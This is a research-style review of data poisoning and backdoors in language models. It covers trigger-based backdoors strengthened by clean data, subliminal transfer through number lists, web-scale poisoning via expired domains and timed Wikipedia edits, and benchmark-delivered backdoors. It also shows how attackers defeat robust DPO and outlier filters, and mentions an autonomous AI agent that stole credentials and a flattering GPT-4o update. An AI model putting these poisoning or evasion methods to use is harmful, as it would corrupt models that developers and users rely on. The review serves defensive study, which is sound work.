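In the linear example, clean data weakly opposes the backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data helps the attacker. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for prompts containing a particular first name, the trigger. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists written without the German instruction, for prompts without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the name appeared, and never otherwise.

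Longer training does not explain this. The same 5,000 examples had no effect when the model trained on them for as many steps as it had on the full mixture. When the model trained on twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean data, at most 4% of its answers were in German. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were.

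Optimal teaching theory suggests an explanation. The poisoned examples alone fit two rules, "show the trait when continuing number lists" and "show the trait when the name appears". The number lists in the clean data don't contain the name, so they rule out the first rule and complete the attacker's teaching set.

Clarke and colleagues express a similar idea as a ridge regression. With p poisoned and c clean examples, the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger in an ordinary conversation is

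1 / (1 + K/p + K/(a + qc)).

q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, while a and K represent the penalties on linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. K is much larger than a, so with only poisoned data the model links the trait to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. With illustrative values of a = 50 and K = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone transmit 3% of the trait. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. More clean data cannot raise it above 1/(1 + K/p), a ceiling that depends on the number of poisoned examples, p. For 500 poisoned examples, the ceiling is 25%.

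The effect occurs only when the clean data resembles the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The effect was also smaller for a more worrying behaviour, gaming a grading criterion. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of this behaviour, under a prompt that asked for it. When they added clean answers to similar tasks, the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%.

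This helps explain why extra clean data did so little to protect the models in other experiments. For every harmful question with a trigger, Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data for Llama included a harmful question without one, followed by a refusal. Their smallest datasets therefore already contained the contrast that a backdoor needs. Benign data also kept the backdoor hidden in *SilentCall*. When there was at least as much benign as poisoned data, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

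Adding clean data helps the attack only up to a point. Clarke and colleagues found that success fell again once an average batch contained less than one poisoned example. That can't be a general limit, because attacks succeeded in Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining runs, where a batch would have needed a billion tokens to contain one poisoned document on average. Clarke and colleagues also worked with small models and mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their results still show that a developer can test a suspicious dataset alone, find no effect, and then create a backdoor by training on it mixed with clean data. Similarly, testing one training stage at a time can miss an attack spread over two.

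### Must the attacker know the learner?

Optimal teaching theory assumes a teacher who knows the learner, but Hu and colleagues' attack works without knowledge of the model's architecture, its tokenizer or the format of its later conversations. Souly and colleagues' poison also worked on four model sizes without being adapted to any of them. In both cases the poisoned text openly shows or describes the behaviour, so any model that learns well from text can pick it up. Knowledge of the learner may still reduce the number of examples needed.

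The number lists are different, because a person inspecting them would find no trace of German. They rely on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a case in which one model is told to be obsessed with cats and then writes sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. According to Clarke and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found that this happens only if both models start from the same weights.

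A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change Δ. On any set of prompts, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The component of this step in the direction of Δ is proportional to

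Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, and other behaviour can change as well. If the two models start from unrelated weights, the calculation no longer applies. An instruction does not change the teacher's weights, so for these experiments the argument is only an analogy.

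An attacker can make this kind of poison without understanding the learner in detail, as long as a closely matching model writes the data. Many developers fine-tune public models, and an attacker who knows which model a developer uses can download it. The attacker may not even need access to the weights, since Cloud and colleagues reliably produced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

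A shared starting point is not always enough, because the training method also matters. With Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, Clarke and colleagues found no transfer of German when they replaced the usual optimiser, AdamW, with plain stochastic gradient descent. When they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, the backdoor appeared but vanished later in most runs. An attacker who can't observe the training may therefore fail even with the right data for the right model.

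Clean data can strengthen poison even when the attacker has no copy of the learner. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the poison consisted of outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book, again with a first name as the trigger. With 600 such examples alone, at most 10% of answers to prompts with the trigger sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the rate to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, although neither model had written the poison.

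## Observation: what is known about poisoning outside the laboratory

The proofs and experiments all assume that the attacker can add to the training data. In practice, an attacker has to gain that access by putting text where a developer's crawler will collect it, publishing a dataset or model that developers download, working as an annotator, or voting as a user. Evidence about access is most detailed for web data, although much of it is several years old.

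### Expired domains

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because cost, privacy or copyright prevents the maintainers from distributing the images, so each developer downloads them from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some of the domains expire, and that whoever buys one controls what later downloaders receive from it.

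"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that $60 spent on expired domains would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million captioned images. That is about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each. Newer datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, so when it came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

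Buying a dataset's expired domains is useful to an attacker only if people still download the data. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private simulation, they replaced 1,000 LAION-400M images (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained an image model on the altered data. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time, even though the attacker could not edit captions.

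Since then, the maintainers of six datasets have published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that let a downloader reject any file that has changed, but three large datasets released in 2023, after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings, came without them. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a developer who required a match would lose two thirds of the dataset.

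### Wikipedia and the open web

Developers train language models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. A snapshot preserves any vandalism present when an article is copied, even if an editor removes it from the article minutes later. In 2022, Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order on published dates, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the process would reach a given article. They estimated from past edits that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would enter the English snapshot. The figure for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

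If 6.5% of malicious edits reach a snapshot, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits to poison 250 articles, the number of documents that was enough for a simple backdoor in pretraining experiments. Wikipedia would probably block the accounts first, though an attacker could improve the odds by choosing articles that few people watch. Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness to Wikipedia and recommended copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until moderators had corrected it.

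An attacker can also publish poisoned text on an ordinary website. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, has no moderators and no trusted earlier copy for comparison. But Wu and colleagues note that this attacker has less control over whether a crawler collects the text and whether it passes the developer's filters.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In the 2018 dataset they found one, whose new owner served advertisements. In LAION-400M, images had changed on about 4.2 million domains. They checked a few thousand of these and found nothing malicious. This is limited reassurance, because they checked only about one in a thousand of the changed domains and the search would miss site owners who altered their own images.

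### Protesters and propagandists

Some people openly try to corrupt training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. There is no good evidence that it has damaged ChatGPT or Gemini.

The theory suggests that making a model generally worse will be difficult, because the poisoned text has to outweigh all the honest text on the same subjects. A backdoor can avoid this problem by relying on a trigger that never appears in honest data. A campaign that concentrated on one obscure subject would have less honest text to outweigh.

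The best-known state-linked case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, an audit of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* found a rate of about 5% and suggested that chatbots cite the network mainly on questions that few reliable sources cover.

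Neither figure shows that the network has poisoned any training data. Chatbots that search the web can find an article while answering a question, without having trained on it. Testing the same models with search switched off would help separate the two explanations, but even then a model could have learned the claim from another site.

### Datasets, checkpoints and packages

Developers also download finished datasets and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Coding agents are an attractive target for this kind of attack because they run commands on their users' machines. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published in November, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, known as remote code execution. Its summary claims that such attacks are feasible but does not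 identify a victim.

Another Microsoft team demonstrated an attack that needs no poisoned data. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that editing just ten neurons could be enough to make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears. The agent still passes its evaluations. A developer could therefore inherit a backdoor from a checkpoint even if all the training data were clean. Microsoft said it had not seen anyone use the technique outside the laboratory.

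Poisoning a model is also cheap. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in an hour for less than $100. Those figures don't include the effort of persuading anyone to use the poisoned model.

The attacks that companies have confirmed look different. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main public host of AI models and datasets, reported a break-in that began with a malicious dataset. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two flaws in the company's processing software to run code on a company machine. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed its own models' involvement.

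The dataset caused harm as software, and no model had to train on it. The incident is still relevant to poisoning because an intruder who can alter files on such a host could poison datasets that honest people had published. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings cover only the systems and logs investigators examined, and do not prove that the intruder never had write access.

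In November 2026, attackers reached AI developers through two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*). The releases appeared on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and stole cloud and GitHub credentials as soon as Python started. "Poisoned" in the title means that the package contained malicious code.

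| Source | What the attacker altered | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minnich and colleagues | Datasets and checkpoints for coding agents | Account of what is possible |
| Kobie | Ten neurons in a model | Demonstration |
| TechNews | An open-weight model | Demonstration |
| Hugging Face | A dataset that ran code | Observed attack |
| Kovacs | A software package | Observed attack |

Neither observed attack relied on false training examples. One possible reason is that malicious code works immediately, while poisoned data works only if a developer trains on it and the backdoor survives. Investigators also know how to recognise malicious code, so they are more likely to find it than poisoned data.

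### Benchmarks that reward the victim

An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset still needs developers to choose it. Wu and colleagues' October 2026 study shows how benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, could give developers a reason to do so. Their attack, BenchDoor, has to plant a backdoor and also raise the model's benchmark score. In terms of optimal teaching theory, the attacker has to use one dataset to teach both the target policy and a skill the developer wants.

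In the simplest version, the attacker leaves the benchmark alone and offers training data that teaches the tested skill, but poisons a small part of it. In other versions, the attacker publishes the benchmark and poisons the test questions. This works if developers train on the test, as some have reportedly done to improve their rankings, or if they ask another model to write similar questions and train on those. The official answers to the poisoned questions are wrong in the way the attacker wants, so a model with the backdoor can score higher by giving them.

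An attacker who controls both the training and test data can plant the same shortcut in each. The model learns the shortcut in training and scores well on the test by using it, even though the test contains no backdoor examples.

Wu and colleagues tried these attacks on two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, using supervised fine-tuning. They used three tasks: answering general-knowledge questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. They poisoned 2% to 10% of the examples. The table shows the range over both models and all three tasks.

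| What the attacker poisons | What the developer trains on | Benchmark gain (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training data | 2.3–37.3 | 92–100% |
| Test questions | The test questions | 19.4–53.2 | 87–100% |
| Test questions | Rewritten questions | 19.2–42.8 | 94–100% |
| Test questions | Rewritten questions, minus close copies | 17.5–42.1 | 90–100% |
| Training data, with a shortcut in both sets | Training data | 14.8–46.8 | 82–100% |

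Rewriting the questions removed triggers made of rare strings but almost always preserved triggers that were topics, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic. A developer who generates new training data from a poisoned test can therefore remove the conspicuous triggers but keep the natural ones.

The benchmark gains are a weaker reason for developers to adopt the poisoned data than they seem. For the general-knowledge and sentiment tasks, the comparison was with a model that had received no extra training, so clean data might have raised the scores just as much. On a general-knowledge test that was not rigged, the poisoned data added only 2.3 and 3.6 points. The largest gains came from rigged tests, where scores often approached 100%, and such a sudden jump in a small model should make a developer suspicious. Wu and colleagues did not test whether developers would adopt the data, and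 they note that a provider's reputation, the price and company policy also matter.

### Annotators and voters

A hired annotator already has access to the data, so successful poisoning depends on whether the developer would notice deliberate errors. There is little public evidence about this, and no well-documented case of an annotator planting a backdoor in a commercial language model. There is evidence that annotators can ignore instructions without the client noticing. In a small 2023 study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used a language model for a summarising task that was meant to collect human writing. Those workers were presumably trying to save time, and a malicious annotator would have a stronger reason to avoid detection.

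Poisoning by users is better documented. Google's Elie Bursztein reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. The spammers were flipping labels in a deployed system, but that system was a classifier, and the attempts were large enough for Google to notice.

Users' votes have also affected a major language model without an attack. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one likely cause. The incident shows that votes can affect a deployed model's behaviour, as controlled tests also suggest. It doesn't show that a small group could steer the model, because the flattery reflected the preferences of very many users.

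### How to read a short list of cases

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so victims may never discover a backdoor. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, argues that the known cases of sabotage may suffer from survivorship bias, since victims are reluctant to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise one.

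We cannot infer from the lack of confirmed cases whether there are no hidden backdoors or dozens, because nobody knows how likely a hidden backdoor is to become public. If each had a 1% chance, independently of the others, 100 backdoors would leave no confirmed case 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If each had a 10% chance, that would happen only about 0.003% of the time.

Reported attempts probably overrepresent the least subtle attackers, because protesters want attention and crude attacks, such as mass false spam reports, are the easiest to catch. Counting attempts also doesn't show how many worked. To establish that one did, an investigator would have to find the false examples in the training data, show that the finished model has the behaviour the attacker wanted, and check that this behaviour disappears when the model is trained without those examples. Outsiders can rarely do this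 for a commercial model, because they lack the training data and the means to repeat the training.

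## Defences that assume an honest teacher

Developers usually have to choose a defence without knowing whether they face an attacker. Many methods for coping with bad data assume that the teacher is honest. Others allow for malice but assume that malicious examples will look unusual or contradict a few examples that the developer trusts. Because a defence is part of the learner, we can use optimal teaching theory to test any of these methods by asking how many examples an attacker who knows about the defence would need to succeed.

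### Learners that expect a teacher

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a human and a robot play a game with one shared payoff, but only the human knows the reward function. The human therefore has a reason to act in ways that reveal it, and the robot has a reason to learn from those actions. The game's definition includes the honest-teacher assumption, because an attacker would have a different payoff.

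*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal human, who just tries to do the task well, from a pedagogic one, who chooses actions that inform the robot. Literal and pedagogic robots each assume that the human is of the matching type. In the paper's example, a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A human who keeps to the pavement therefore gives a pedagogic robot much stronger evidence that the grass is forbidden than it gives a literal robot.

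Brown and Niekum built a pedagogic learner by modifying Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The standard method scores each possible reward function by how well it explains the demonstrated actions. They multiply that score by exp(−λ · gap), where the gap is the difference in informativeness between the actual demonstrations and those an optimal teacher of that reward function would have given. A larger λ expresses more confidence that the demonstrator is teaching, and λ = 0 gives the standard method.

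In a chain of coloured states, one demonstration fit several policies, and the standard method rated them equally. The new learner favoured the policy that treats orange and black states as equally good, because a teacher with other preferences would have shown a different route. It also learned more efficiently on a ball-sorting task with 50 random reward functions. But Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm chose the demonstrations for that task, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was correct.

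### Why strong inferences help a liar

Suppose the robot in the grass example starts out undecided and assumes a 1% chance that the human makes a mistake. The table shows the probability it then assigns to the grass being allowed.

| What the robot has seen | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| One walk on the pavement | 34% | 1% |
| One walk on the pavement, one across the grass | 96% | 50% |

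If the grass is allowed but an attacker wants the robot to avoid it, one walk on the pavement makes the pedagogic robot 99% sure that the grass is forbidden. The literal robot needs seven such walks to become equally sure. If an honest person crosses the grass after one misleading walk, the literal robot correctly concludes that the grass is allowed, but the pedagogic robot is left undecided.

Each demonstration multiplies the robot's odds that the grass is forbidden by the ratio of the action's probability if the grass is forbidden to its probability if the grass is allowed. For a walk on the pavement, this ratio is about 2 for the literal robot and 99 for the pedagogic one. A larger ratio lets an honest teacher use fewer examples, but an attacker gets the same ratio, because it depends on the demonstrator the robot assumes, not the one it has. Brown and Niekum's λ has a similar effect.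 If the gap is 0.5 larger under one reward function than under another, the first function's probability falls relative to the second's by a factor of 1.6 when λ = 1 and 148 when λ = 10.

The attacker's walk on the pavement is also a good way to do the task. Truthful examples could not force the consistent learner in the threshold example to a wrong answer, but they can mislead a learner that draws conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples.

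Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a literal human for a teacher is never better than the reverse mistake. They compare the shared payoffs of the four possible pairs:

pedagogic robot, pedagogic human ≥ literal robot, pedagogic human ≥ literal robot, literal human ≥ pedagogic robot, literal human.

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is, by definition, the best response to the human it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does.

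Both robots were also tested on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or lose them points. Some only had to score well, while others also earned points if a later learner did well after watching them. The pedagogic robot did worst with the people just doing the task. Even with people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, although that difference was not statistically significant.

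One reason is that many of the people trying to teach did not behave as the pedagogic model predicted, and it described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mix of teachers lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot, but it explains only part of the gap. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help. The people who trained a simulated dog for Chuang and colleagues also fell short of the optimal teacher, so a learner that assumes optimal teaching is likely to misread honest people too.

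None of these studies tested a malicious teacher, and the theorem does not cover one because its middle step assumes that the human is trying to raise the shared payoff. Enough misleading demonstrations will still deceive a robot that reads people literally, although the attacker needs more of them, seven instead of one in the grass example.

### Correcting for random flips

Other methods assume only that errors are random. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that each preference label flips independently with the same probability ε, below one half, and changes DPO's loss so that the errors cancel out on average.

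Let ℓ⁺ be the usual loss on a pair with its recorded label, and ℓ⁻ the loss with that label reversed. We want a combination aℓ⁺ + bℓ⁻ whose average equals the loss on the true label. Call the loss T for the true label and F for the wrong one. If the label is intact, the combination equals aT + bF, and if it has flipped, aF + bT. The average is

T · [(1 − ε)a + εb] + F · [εa + (1 − ε)b].

This equals T for every T and F only if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving for a and b gives the corrected loss:

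[(1 − ε)ℓ⁺ − εℓ⁻] / (1 − 2ε).

For example, let ε = 0.1, T = 0.2 and F = 1.7. The ordinary loss averages 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.35, which is too high. The corrected loss is 0.0125 for an intact label and 1.8875 for a flipped one, which averages to 0.2.

The correction works only on average. Ordinary DPO pushes the policy towards each recorded label with a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy implies for that label. Chowdhury and colleagues show that their loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to this weight for every pair. They acknowledge that this pushes the policy harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. The extra pushes still help overall because most labels are correct.

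The method also needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 6.25 times as many at 30%.

When the errors are random, the correction works well. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels at random. Ordinary DPO ended with an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels.

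### Twenty flips on one topic

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, 20 of them about one topic, and 20 labels are flipped. The flip rate is 2% whether an attacker or careless annotators flipped them, so a developer who estimates the rate perfectly still cannot tell which it was from the rate alone.

If the 20 flips are random, they hit the topic 0.4 times on average and miss it entirely about two thirds of the time. The chance that they reverse at least half of its labels is less than one in a trillion, but an attacker can aim all 20 at the topic.

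Suppose that honest annotators chose the better response in 18 of the 20 pairs, and that the model can learn this topic's preference separately from everything else. If a share q of the recorded labels favours the better response, setting the gradient of the corrected loss to zero gives an estimated preference of

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

| | Flips on the topic | Labels favouring the better response | Corrected estimate |
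|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.4 on average | 88.4% on average | 90% |
| Attacker | 20 | 10% | 8.3% |

The correction recovers the true figure of 90% when the flips are random, but against the attacker it gives an estimate slightly further from the truth than the raw labels do.

The attacker can do better by flipping only the 18 correct labels. All 20 labels then favour the worse response, and the formula gives −2%, which cannot be a probability. In practice, the corrected loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer, until a penalty or the end of training stops it. If the attacker only wants to reverse the majority, 10 flips (1% of the dataset) are enough.

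Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested the correction against deliberate flips. They used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and trained log-linear policies on fixed features from a small language model. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs where a flip shifts the gradient most, and with their earlier greedy attack, which aims at a target policy. The table shows how far each trained policy diverged from the policy ordinary DPO learns from clean labels, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt.

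| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Most influential pairs | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Robust DPO removed three quarters of the damage from random flips but nearly quadrupled the damage from targeted ones. Yang and colleagues explain that targeted flips violate the method's assumption that errors are independent. At ε = 0.3, the method gives every pair an extra weight of 0.75 towards its recorded label, so one flip shifts the gradient 2.5 times as far as it would under ordinary DPO. This extra weight stays the same however confident the model becomes.

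DR-DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly, assuming that these are the errors. Yang and colleagues point out that once a model starts to fit the false labels, it fits the honest pairs that contradict them badly. The method may then suppress the honest data.

### Checking against trusted examples

A developer who cannot check a whole dataset may still be able to verify a few examples. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) uses such examples to find errors in the rest. Its algorithm, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make the trained model give the right answers on the trusted items. An expert then checks the labels that DUTI flags. This is Mei and Zhu's attack problem with the defender as the teacher, and Zhang and colleagues solve it the same way, by replacing the learner's training with an equation.

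Unlike the random-flip correction, DUTI can find errors that all go in the same direction. In one test, 24 of 100 points on a curve, all around a single peak, had the wrong sign. With three trusted points on one side of the peak, DUTI flagged errors throughout the peak, whereas two simpler methods found only those near the trusted points. In another test, 133 of 400 images of handwritten digits had wrong labels. With 160 trusted images, DUTI restored the correct labels for more than half of them in fewer than 200 suggestions.

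Zhang and colleagues state that the trusted items must be informative. One of their examples is a hiring dataset biased against well-educated applicants from one group. If both trusted applicants came from the other group, their labels would be correct but would not help detect the bias. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a target that the trusted items are unlikely to cover.

In the example with 1,000 pairs, 2% of the data concerns the attacker's topic. If the developer verifies 50 new pairs drawn at random from the same mix of topics, there is a 36% chance that none of them concerns that topic. The developer would need 149 pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one, and more for a narrower topic. Verified pairs would almost certainly not contain a secret backdoor trigger, however many there were. (Later training on clean data also relies on trusted examples, and it removed some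 backdoors in the experiments but not others.)

DUTI can also raise false alarms. If the model is too simple for the task, or the trusted items come from a region with little training data, the model may get them wrong even though every training label is correct. The 2018 version could handle only thousands of training examples, far fewer than language models use.

### Filters for unusual data

Outlier filters need no trusted examples. They discard the training points that look least like the others, for instance those furthest from their class average. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that such defences assume poison lies far from clean data, so an attacker can defeat them by optimising poison to avoid detection.

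*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that this works against five common filters. Adding 3% poisoned data to the training sets of linear classifiers raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, even after the developer filtered the data. The filters stopped every earlier attack tested, because those attacks did not take filters into account.

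Some filters measure the distance from each point to its nearest neighbours, and an attacker can defeat them by clustering the poison. Suppose a filter removes any point whose fifth-nearest neighbour is too far away. It removes a single strange example, but if the attacker submits six copies, each copy has five neighbours at a distance of zero. The smallest teaching sets for logistic regression already consist of identical copies, so they pass this filter. A search for duplicates would catch exact copies but might miss a tight cluster of slightly different points.

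Filters that measure each point's distance from its class average are harder to fool with a small cluster of poisoned points. Koh and colleagues attack these filters by adding them to the attacker's optimisation problem as constraints. One of their attacks first finds a model that fits the training data well but does badly on new data, and then constructs poisoned points that teach the learner this model. These points then have a low loss, so a defence that removes badly fitted points keeps them.

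A filter that rejects long examples raises the teaching dimension, which is the smallest number of examples an attacker needs. With λ = 1 and a target of norm 2, an attacker who writes the whole dataset needs 15 examples to teach logistic regression. The attacker needs 19 if the filter rejects every example longer than 0.3, and 45 if the limit is 0.1. But a tighter filter also removes more honest data.

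Koh and colleagues' attackers know the clean training data, the test data and the developer's training procedure, which few real attackers would. Koh and colleagues also considered only automatic filters, so a person might still notice a poisoned example. For language models, however, having a person read each example may not be enough. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

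### What protection costs when nobody attacks

Proponents of these methods can reply that most errors are honest mistakes. Every large preference dataset contains mistakes and disagreements, and a developer who prepares for the worst case may keep losing accuracy to guard against an attack that never happens.

Some evidence supports this reply. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Chowdhury and colleagues assumed a flip rate of 10% and measured how much preference training improved Llama 2's win rate over its starting model. The improvement was 51% with their correction, 46% with ordinary DPO, and 39% with a more cautious method that treats every label as slightly doubtful.

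Yang and colleagues found a larger penalty for using defences on clean data, though it varied widely between methods. WDPO and KLDPO, which are designed for a shift in the kind of preferences a model will meet, were the most stable methods in the table. But when trained on clean labels, they ended up more than twice as far from the clean DPO policy as ordinary DPO did after 30% random flips. Yang and colleagues also tested one of their own defences on clean data. It discards the pairs whose flips could do the most damage. Discarding 30% of the dataset led to a divergence of 0.018, while reducing the weight of those pairs instead led to 0.007.

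If harm is proportional to divergence, these figures allow a rough estimate of when each defence is better than ordinary DPO. Robust DPO reduces divergence by 0.031 when labels are flipped at random, but increases it by 0.790 when the flips are aimed at a target policy. If these are the only two possibilities, robust DPO is better on average only when the probability of targeted flips is below about 4%. WDPO increases divergence by 0.096 when the labels are clean and reduces it by 0.186 when someone has made targeted flips. If these are the only two possibilities, WDPO is better on average only when the probability of an attack is above about 34%.

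The divergence measures only the distance from the clean policy, so a policy could be further away without giving worse answers. No one has shown that the effects would be the same size in a full language model. The estimates also assume that an attacker controls 30% of the labels, which Yang and colleagues call a severe stress test. A smaller attack would usually do less damage, so an attack would have to be more likely for a defence to be worth using. In their tests with smaller attacks, some of their defences introduced bias that could outweigh the damage they prevented.

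## Defences built for a malicious teacher

A developer who expects deliberate attacks can build a defence around what the attacker wants or around how much data the attacker can change. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic take the first approach. The learner sees only the poisoned rewards. It assumes the attacker made the smallest change that makes the target policy outperform every other policy by a chosen margin, and uses that assumption to work out what the true rewards might have been.

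### Working backwards from the attack

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions. The attacker's preferred action has a true reward of 0.1 and the other has 0.9, and the attacker wants the preferred action to appear better by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by the sum of squares, moves each reward by 0.45, so the learner sees 0.55 for the preferred action and 0.45 for the other. Without a defence, the learner always takes the preferred action and earns a true reward of 0.1.

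Because the gap equals the attacker's margin exactly, a learner with the defence infers that the true rewards must be 0.55 − α and 0.45 + α for some α of at least 0. Always taking the second action guarantees only 0.45, and taking the first more than half the time could earn an arbitrarily low reward. The learner therefore takes each action half the time, which earns an average of 0.5 whatever α is.

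In larger problems, the same reasoning leads to a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In a simulation with four states, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. (The paper's caption assigns the −0.42 to the poisoned rewards, but its comparison makes sense only if that score is under the true rewards.) If actions have little influence on later states, the defence can roughly halve the learner's loss, as it does in the two-action example. In less favourable environments, the defended policy can be worse than the attacker's policy by any amount.

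The proof no longer applies if the attacker makes more than the smallest change. The learner has to set an upper limit on the margin it expects. If the limit is 0.2 and the attacker uses a margin of 0.3, the learner sees rewards of 0.65 and 0.35, treats them as genuine and adopts the attacker's policy. This attack needs a change only 22% larger. Without the limit, the learner would treat genuine rewards as poisoned too, and would take each action half the time even if the genuine rewards were 0.9 and 0.1.

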